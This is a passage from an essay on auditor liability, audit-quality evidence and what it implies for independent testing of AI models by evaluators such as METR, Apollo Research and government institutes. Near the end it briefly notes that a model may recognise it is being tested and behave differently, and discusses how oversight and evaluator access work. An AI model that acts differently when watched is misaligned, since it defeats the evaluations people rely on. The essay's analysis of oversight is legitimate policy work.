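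The New Jersey Supreme Court went much further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). Harry and Barry Rosenblum had sold their catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores in exchange for Giant shares, which became worthless after Giant's accounts proved fraudulent. The court held that Giant's auditor owed a duty to anyone it should reasonably have foreseen would receive the accounts from Giant for a proper business purpose.

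The court reasoned that carmakers already owed a duty to strangers who bought their cars, under another decision written by Cardozo, and that audits existed largely for outsiders. It expected liability to make auditors more careful, and thought they could buy insurance and pass the cost to their clients. Its evidence on insurance came mainly from the 1970s, but the auditors had offered no figures to support their prediction of catastrophic premiums.

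Under this test, the Rosenblums could sue because Giant gave them the accounts, but an investor who got the same accounts elsewhere might have no claim. The California Supreme Court later objected that this distinction had no principled basis, since the second investor is just as foreseeable and the auditor doesn't control who the company gives its accounts to.

Few courts adopted New Jersey's test, which a judicial opinion reprinted in the casebook chapter *B. Economic Harm* calls "generally disfavored". New Jersey's legislature abandoned it in 1995. An accountant there is now liable to a non-client only if the accountant knew at the outset, or later agreed, that a specific person would receive the work for a specific transaction. The accountant must also have known that this person intended to rely on the work, and have told the person that they understood this.

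*Cast Art* shows how strict the statute is. Cast Art, which made collectible figurines, merged with a rival, Papel, after obtaining KPMG's audits of it. Papel had been recording sales of goods that were still in trailers on its own property. The merged business failed, and the trial court entered a $38.1 million judgment against KPMG. The New Jersey Supreme Court dismissed the whole claim. KPMG had agreed in November 1999 to do the audits, and Cast Art became interested in Papel only the following spring. KPMG may have learned later that the merger depended on its work, but it never agreed to that use. *The Privity Law*, from the state's society of accountants (NJCPA), describes this as a strict reading.

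*Bily* gives the fullest argument against the foreseeability test. A jury had awarded Osborne's investors about $4.3 million, and the California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that the client prepares its own accounts and controls who sees them, yet the auditor is often the only defendant with money left when the client collapses. It said lenders and investors can protect themselves by investigating, bargaining for better terms or commissioning their own audit. The majority also doubted that wider liability would improve audits much, and thought auditors might instead avoid young industries in which many companies fail, a description that seems to fit AI.

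In California, only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. Readers who meet the section 552 test can sue for negligent misrepresentation, and reasonably foreseeable readers can sue for intentional fraud. Osborne's investors got nothing, because the jury had already rejected their misrepresentation and fraud claims.

The self-protection argument is weaker when the reader has little chance to investigate. In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), a homeowners' association sued architects over a design that allegedly made its members' homes unsafe. The California Supreme Court let the claim proceed, partly because ordinary home buyers can't realistically check an architect's work. A hospital can protect itself better than a home buyer can, but not as well as a venture capitalist. It has lawyers and can negotiate, but it may not know how to test an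 AI system, and the vendor may not allow testing.

### England after Caparo

In the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court at the time reached a similar position to section 552. Caparo had taken over Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, whose audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that the true result was a loss of more than £400,000 and sued the auditor, Touche Ross. (A firm with Touche in its name was the defendant in *Ultramares*, *Rosenblum* and *Caparo*.)

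The judges held that Touche Ross owed Caparo no duty when Caparo bought the shares. Parliament required company audits so that shareholders could together oversee the directors, not to help people trade shares. It made no difference that Caparo already owned some shares, or that Fidelity was an obvious takeover target.

Lord Bridge wrote that an auditor owes a claimant a duty of care only if the auditor knows that its statement will reach the claimant, either individually or as a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or type of transaction. The claimant must also be very likely to rely on the statement. Lord Bridge repeated Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability, and also thought a wider duty would give strangers an unwarranted right to use an expert's work for their own purposes.

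### The hospital's chances

Whether the auditor owed the hospital a duty depends on facts that the hospital's managers may not have known when they read the report. Consider three versions of events:

- **General report:** The vendor tells the auditor nothing about who will read the report, and later emails it to the hospital.
- **Group of bidders' customers:** Before the work starts, the vendor tells the auditor that it is bidding for contracts with five unnamed hospitals and will give each of them the report.
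- **Named hospital:** The vendor names the hospital before the work starts, and the auditor writes to the hospital to acknowledge that it will rely on the report in deciding whether to buy.

| Test | General report | Five unnamed hospitals | Named hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (*Ultramares*, *Credit Alliance*) | Probably no duty | Probably no duty | Duty |
| Section 552, as in *Bily* | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | Duty |
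| *Rosenblum* | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| New Jersey since 1995 | No duty | No duty | Duty |
| England (*Caparo*) | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | Duty |

The general report is a closer case than it appears in the table. A company's accounts have dozens of uses, but an opinion that a system predicts hospital discharges accurately has few uses besides persuading hospitals to buy the system. The hospital could argue that informing buyers was the "end and aim" of the work, as it was for the bean weigher. The auditor would reply that the weigher had one buyer and one load of beans in mind, while this vendor might sell to three hospitals or 3,000. A court applying section 552 could reasonably rule for either side, particularly if the report describes its intended readers.

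An auditor may also owe a duty when a regulator relies on its opinion. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), California's insurance commissioner sued an insurer's auditor, and the state Court of Appeal applied *Bily* and section 552 to decide whether the auditor could owe a duty to the interests the commissioner represented.

### Claims by investors

Legislatures have given investors some rights that the hospital lacks, because it bought software, not shares. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a registered offering sue over false statements in the registration statement, the document (including the prospectus) that a company files with the SEC. The auditor has to prove due diligence, meaning that after a reasonable investigation it had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that its statement was true. The investor doesn't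 have to prove that the auditor was careless.

In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), Peat Marwick, the auditor of a company that built bowling alleys, failed to prove that it had made a reasonable investigation. Its accountant spent about 20 hours checking for late changes in the company's finances, and the judge found that he had accepted glib answers to his questions.

Section 11 also limits auditors' liability in other ways. The California Supreme Court notes that investors can recover only their out-of-pocket loss, and that total damages can't exceed the amount of the offering. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can be misleading if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

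An expert is liable under section 11 only for statements that the company attributes to the expert with the expert's consent. The section covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". Under section 7 of the same act, the company must file the expert's written consent if it names the expert as having prepared or certified part of the document. If the AI vendor wanted to cite its auditor's opinion this way in a prospectus, the auditor could read the draft, ask for changes or refuse consent.

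Most share trading happens after an offering. Investors who sue over those trades usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits fraud, and their claims are harder to win. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a brokerage firm had stolen customers' money for years and let nobody else open his mail. The customers argued that a competent auditor would have discovered the mail rule and become suspicious. The Supreme Court held that negligence wasn't enough, because section 10(b) requires an intent to deceive. Most lower courts also accept extreme recklessness. Since 1995, investors have had to set out facts that strongly suggest the required state of mind before they can obtain the auditor's internal documents, which often contain the best evidence.

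Section 18 of the 1934 act lets investors sue over false statements in documents filed with the SEC, but only if they relied on those statements. An auditor has a defence if it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false.

### How auditors limit what they might pay

A disclaimer is the simplest protection. In *Hedley Byrne* (1964), a bank gave a favourable reference for a customer but disclaimed responsibility for it, and the House of Lords held that the disclaimer protected the bank. But in *Smith v Bush* (1989), the same court used a statute on unfair terms to strike down the disclaimer of a surveyor who had carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender. The buyer had paid the surveyor's fee. An English court would probably protect a hospital buying software less than someone buying a home, because the hospital is a business customer.

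Auditors also restrict who may use a report. A SOC 2 report usually names its permitted readers, often including prospective customers who know enough to understand it. That wording excludes the general public, but the hospital could cite it as evidence that the auditor had such customers in mind. Many firms therefore ask outside readers to sign a letter accepting that the firm owes them no duty. If someone in the hospital's purchasing department signed one to get the report, the hospital's negligence claim would probably fail.

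Caps on damages in the auditor's contract generally bind only the client. The SEC no longer considers an auditor independent if a client agrees to indemnify the auditor for the auditor's own negligence, which limits the protection that public company auditors in the United States can negotiate. British companies can agree to a cap with their auditor if shareholders approve. A German statute limits an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence to €16 million per audit of a listed company.

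Proportionate liability matters most when the client is bankrupt. Suppose a court finds the bankrupt vendor 80% responsible for the hospital's $3 million loss and the auditor 20% responsible. The hospital could collect the full $3 million from the auditor under joint and several liability, but only $600,000 under proportionate liability. US states differ on which rule applies. In section 10(b) cases, a defendant that didn't knowingly break the law generally pays only its share, but an auditor sued under section 11 can still have to pay the full damages.

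An auditor's insurance affects how much a winning claimant can collect, though it doesn't reduce the auditor's liability. One plan that the New Jersey Supreme Court described in *Rosenblum* covered firms with fewer than 250 staff for up to $5 million, and excluded intentional fraud. Such exclusions remain common, and they create an awkward choice for a reader like the hospital, because alleging fraud may get around the duty problem but also allow the insurer to refuse to pay.

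### What people actually recover

A reader who wasn't the client, wasn't an intended recipient and didn't buy shares usually recovers nothing from the auditor. Ultramares, Osborne's investors and Cast Art each persuaded a jury that the audit was negligent, but lost their awards on appeal because the auditor owed them no duty. Appeals that make new law aren't a representative sample of disputes, and many claims end in confidential settlements. As a result, there are no good figures on the average payout.

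Investors sometimes recover large sums. Ernst & Young paid $335 million in 1999 to settle claims by shareholders of Cendant, a travel and franchise company that had inflated its profits. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion, but most came from banks, and Arthur Andersen contributed only around $100 million. Even a large settlement can cover only a small share of investors' losses. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, generally finds that the median settlement is less than a tenth of its estimate of those losses.

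Clients are in a stronger position because the auditor clearly owes them a duty. After Colonial Bank failed in 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over the bank's legal claims and sued PwC for failing to detect a mortgage fraud. A judge awarded $625 million, and PwC settled for $335 million in 2019.

The vendor's bankruptcy trustee could sue the auditor under the original contract and share any proceeds among the vendor's creditors, including the hospital if it has a valid claim against the vendor. But if the vendor's managers had deceived the auditor, many American courts would hold their misconduct against the trustee and dismiss the case.

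## Do these rules make audits more accurate?

Readers rarely recover their losses from an auditor, so they would be much better off if the rules prevented wrong opinions. It is hard to test whether they do, because usually nobody knows what a perfect audit would have found. The best experiment on the subject got around this problem by studying pollution, where a second team can repeat the measurement.

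### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements.

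Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. At the selected plants:

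- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

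Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old arrangement. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

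Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed that a plant complied. The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired it, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors. Some false reporting continued, and at the selected plants 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

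The selected plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

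The experiment shows that the package worked, but it can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because the selected plants got all three together. The bonus started a year later. Reported pollution at the selected plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whom the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, which tentatively suggests that the repeat readings mattered.

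Nobody knows how much independence would have achieved alone. The researchers expected any one part of the package to do little by itself. An auditor with a secure fee but no checks could still take a bribe, and one that faces checks but needs clients to rehire it still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

Financial auditors in the United States are subject to inspections, which somewhat resemble the repeat readings, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Who pays probably matters in finance too. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

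Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) wrote it into national rules for environmental audits but left fees to separate guidelines. Auditors elsewhere in India may therefore not be subject to the full set of measures that worked.

### What inspectors find in audit files

The PCAOB's inspectors don't recount a company's bicycles. If the auditor's file lacks enough evidence for the opinion, the audit goes into Part I.A of the inspection report, and the share of inspected audits that end up there is the firm's deficiency rate. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

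| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. A later staff report describes further improvement at many firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Audits of brokerage firms do much worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*).

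An audit can be deficient and still reach the right conclusion. In one case from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the auditor hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue, but the prices may well have been correct. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 inspected audits led a company to correct its accounts. That figure is weaker evidence of accurate accounts than it seems, because inspectors generally see only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures and often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong.

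The rates also don't describe a typical audit. Of the 64 Deloitte audits in the 2025 inspection, inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four. All of the deficient Deloitte audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risk-based group, so none of the 24 random audits in those two years was deficient. This is encouraging, but if 10% of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include no deficient audits about 8% of the time.

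Comparing years is even harder. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), before rising to 26% in 2022 and then falling to 8%. Audit quality probably didn't change that much in five years. The rate partly depends on the inspectors, who choose different audits each year and may become stricter or more lenient.

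CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that leniency may explain the firms' improved results. The SEC has recently replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%, and the post puts the odds of the actual drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. That calculation can't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected, but calls this speculation about a confidential process. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

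Enforcement has also slowed. The board completed 28 auditing cases in 2025 before its chair left in July and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Worldwide, the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, as Accounting Today reported in *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. So the 8% may not mean that American audits have become much better.

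Better evidence comes from Lamoreaux (2016), *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, which compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't because some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weak controls. The two groups did not differ in these ways before inspections began.

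More warnings could mean that auditors had become better or just more cautious. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, come closer to settling which it was. They found that when inspectors identified more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions on controls, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors. The firm also charged higher fees.

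### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth about €24 billion at its peak in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. EY had given Wirecard clean audit opinions for about ten years, even though Germany had licensed auditors, written standards, independence rules and an oversight body with inspectors.

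The money was supposedly in bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without asking the bank in Singapore directly. In 2020, EY sought direct confirmation from two Philippine banks where the money had supposedly moved. The banks replied that the documents were fake, and EY refused to sign the accounts.

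The Financial Times had been publishing evidence of false accounting since January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In 2023, the audit oversight body concluded that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. When EY audited Wirecard, Germany capped auditors' liability for ordinary negligence at €4 million, a quarter of today's limit and a tiny fraction of the missing cash.

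Wirecard shows that an audit firm under all these rules can go years without doing one of the most basic checks in auditing. One scandal can't show how often audits fail, though, because nobody writes about the frauds that an auditor's letter to a bank prevented.

### When auditors have more to lose in court

The threat of a lawsuit might make auditors check more carefully or just make them more cautious in their conclusions, and it is hard to tell which from most research on liability.

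Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, studied companies going public. Auditors face stricter liability for the accounts in the offering, under section 11, than for most later accounts, under section 10(b). The companies made more conservative accounting estimates in the offering accounts, and the auditors charged more to audit those accounts. The auditor's liability may not explain all of this, because the directors and the banks selling the shares also face section 11 claims.

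*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that in states with broader auditor liability, auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found that auditors warned of a smaller share of bankruptcies in advance after Congress made investor lawsuits harder in 1995. A missing warning before a bankruptcy is clearly a failure, but the study covered only bankrupt companies, so it can't show how many healthy ones auditors had wrongly warned about before 1995.

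Lennox and Li (2012), however, found no sign that audits got worse when British audit firms switched to limited liability (*The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*). Before the switch, partners risked their personal wealth if a claim exceeded the firm's assets and insurance. Perhaps the remaining threats to the firm's money and reputation were enough to maintain audit quality.

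### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later failed. SEC Rule 436(g) had let companies quote ratings in a prospectus without making the agencies liable as experts under section 11. Congress repealed that rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Companies then needed an agency's consent to quote its rating, and an agency that consented would be liable in much the same way as an auditor.

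The agencies quickly announced that they would not let companies quote their ratings, according to Treasury & Risk's *Raters Strike Before Ink Is Dry* (2010). The market for new asset-backed securities (investments backed by assets such as car loans) then froze, because SEC rules required the prospectus for many of them to disclose ratings. Within days, SEC staff wrote to Ford's lending company that they would not recommend action against issuers who left the ratings out, and in November 2010 they extended this relief indefinitely. Sellers of ordinary corporate bonds did not have to disclose ratings, so they could omit them.

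Auditors routinely consent to being named as experts, even though it exposes them to liability under section 11. A company generally can't register a share offering without audited accounts, so the auditor can charge for the risk. The rating agencies lost little by refusing consent, because investors could still look up the ratings elsewhere.

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies for fraud, and for the SEC to punish the agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, compares corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012. They think these changes matter more to their results than the expert liability that the agencies avoided.

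After the act, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade were 1.19 times as high, allowing for the borrower's finances and the state of the economy. The odds of a false warning, meaning a low rating for a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. The increase in false warnings is less striking than it looks, because most low-rated bonds don't default in any given year and almost any general lowering of ratings will therefore produce more of them.

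Investors' reactions are stronger evidence. Before the act, a downgrade lowered the price of a company's bonds by 1.02% on average and its shares by 2.46%. Afterwards they fell by only 0.65% and 1.25%, which suggests that investors took downgrades less seriously. All these changes were larger in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small market share. The two market leaders, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, probably had more valuable reputations to protect there. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies gave lower ratings to protect themselves, because people punish an agency for being too optimistic but rarely for being too pessimistic.

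Later research is more favourable to liability. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) found that agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, and that fewer of those upgrades ended in a reversal or a default. Decisions to downgrade changed little. These results are compatible with the earlier findings that downgrades became less informative to investors, since the added care went into upgrades, which could get agencies sued.

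Ratings also became more mechanical. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently* found that after the act, companies with the same grade resembled one another more closely, but ratings carried less information. Caution also hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies without ratings.

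### Better audits or thicker files

A sceptic could argue that professional rules mostly produce defensive paperwork. BF Borgers had records of meetings that never took place, KPMG staff improved files they knew inspectors would read, and inspectors rarely establish whether a company's accounts are right. On this view, firms learn to satisfy inspectors, and readers pay higher fees for opinions about as reliable as before.

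The evidence better supports the view that the rules work imperfectly, at least for inspection. The auditors in the DeFond and Lennox study gave adverse opinions to clients that deserved them, so they did more than improve their paperwork. Paperwork also has some value when someone else uses it to check the work. A competent inspector would have seen from EY's Wirecard files that the letter from the Singapore bank was missing.

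Sceptics have a stronger case on liability. Courts mostly hear from people who lost money because an assessment was too favourable, so assessors can protect themselves by being pessimistic, vague or silent. The rating agencies seem to have done some of each. The Gujarat bonus instead paid auditors for matching a second measurement, which comes much closer to rewarding accuracy.

### What could carry over to testing AI

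Repeat testing probably transfers best to AI audits. If an evaluator reports that 12 of 1,000 dangerous requests got a useful answer, another team could send 200 of those requests to the same version of the chatbot a week later, provided the developer had kept that version available. The results wouldn't match exactly, because a chatbot's answers vary, but a large difference would expose invented or careless results.

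A second team that only repeated the evaluator's requests wouldn't discover that the evaluator had forgotten to test the model in Welsh. Gujarat's regulator had already decided which pollutants to measure and set a limit for each, whereas an AI evaluator often chooses both the tests and the threshold. The second team could write some requests of its own, but it might then get a different result only because it was better at attacking chatbots.

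The 80% fall in false readings is unlikely to carry over to AI audits. Many Gujarat auditors were apparently making up numbers, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this on a similar scale. If a developer's money influences an evaluator, it seems more likely to affect which tests the evaluator runs and how it words the findings.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy, but random assignment needs interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while very few organisations can test whether a leading AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books, which would also make sense for evaluators who need time to learn a developer's systems.

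Accurate reports may also change little unless someone acts on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The White House Accord has no comparable penalty, so a developer could receive an accurate and alarming report and carry on as before.

The main lesson of Wirecard applies quite directly to AI evaluators, who often test a model through special access from the developer and may take the developer's word that customers will get the same model with the same safeguards. They could check by sending some of their test requests through an ordinary customer account.

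For liability purposes, an evaluator is more like a rating agency than an auditor of past accounts, because its readers mostly want to know what a model will do in future. If evaluators became liable as experts for favourable findings, some would probably refuse to let developers cite their findings, and others would attach a warning to every model. Extra warnings could do harm even when the danger is a chemical weapon, because readers may start to ignore them. Investors reacted less to downgrades once rating agencies became more cautious, and a hospital or an insurer that saw the same warning on every model would probably stop reading it.

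## How independent are METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes?

Gujarat's auditors became more honest once the plants no longer chose and paid them. METR goes further by taking no funding from AI companies. Apollo Research asks developers to pay a market fee, and the British and American government institutes spend public money. But while plants in Gujarat had to let their auditors in, METR, Apollo and the institutes usually need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, and sometimes to publish what they found.

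### Where the money comes from

METR is funded mostly by donations. It refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Including donations made at an employee's direction prevents employees from giving through a charitable fund instead.

Other evaluators set different limits on funding. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations had no conditions, and neither company gave anything itself. Still, a report that lowered Anthropic's value could make some of Transluce's donors poorer.

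METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, which also evaluates AI models. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and so regulates the companies METR evaluates. Funding from the institute and the AI Office seems unlikely to make METR more lenient with developers.

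METR's donation rule, as METR summarises it, covers people who work for AI companies but not people who invest in them. For example, METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the evaluators' own standard for letting donors keep such stakes undisclosed. The accountants' rules offer little guidance on donors' investments, because accounting firms don't have donors.

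Donors could also push evaluators in the other direction, because many of them fear an AI catastrophe and may give more after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has spent a lot of it on AI safety. Evaluators are therefore accused of being too friendly with developers and of being too frightened of their products, and the same person could be both.

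METR does accept one valuable thing from developers, which is free tokens, the units of text by which they bill the use of their models. METR calls the amount "significant" without giving a value, and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for testing the developer's own model seem harmless, because METR needs access to the model to test it, but those for its general research and programming are more like a gift. Under the AICPA's ethics code, a firm generally loses its independence if it accepts a gift from a client, unless the gift is clearly insignificant.

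Apollo takes a different view of payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and better-established industries, and that Apollo generally asks for a market fee until some better mechanism exists. This is reasonable, because the developers are among the richest companies in the world and a charity that tests their products for free in effect subsidises them. Donors can also lose interest just as demand for testing grows.

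Four rules are meant to keep those fees from affecting the results:

- Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

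The second rule is useful because a developer could otherwise disguise a bonus as a research grant. Under the third, a colleague can replace an analyst who owns shares in the developer, but that colleague may still report to a manager who owns shares. The SEC's rules deal with this by extending the ban on shareholdings up the chain of command.

Apollo's norms also give no figure for how much of its income comes from any one developer, so readers can't compare that share with the international code's 15% threshold. Apollo now offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer used Watcher and then hired Apollo to assess its monitoring, Apollo would be checking its own work.

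Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. The British government put up £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. No developer can cut these budgets, but ministers can, and they can also redirect the institutes' work. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

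A government that wants a developer's software or investment has some reason not to embarrass the developer. Britain's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered both possible investment in data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. Anthropic also backs the Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute launched that summer. An accounting firm with similar ties would have to explain them to its client's audit committee, though these ties do not show that anyone softened a test result.

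CAISI's conflict is more explicit. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, it also gave it the job of representing American interests abroad and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about evaluation. This looks like an advocacy threat whenever CAISI compares American and foreign models. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that American AI dominates. CAISI's measurements may well have been right, but a hospital in Brazil choosing between the two countries' models would do well to find someone else who had repeated them.

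### Who lets the evaluators in

Developers decide who sees their models and in what form, and researchers who test a model without permission risk losing access or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking because DeepSeek had published the weights, the files needed to run them, but the leading American developers keep their weights private.

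Until recently, invited evaluators often got access to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is too limited and comes too late. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

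In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to improve on this by embedding outside evaluators in their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive such access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

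An evaluator given better access still has no right to keep it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. This seems correct, and would apply equally to Apollo. The institutes' agreements with developers are also voluntary, although a government can persuade a company in ways a charity can't.

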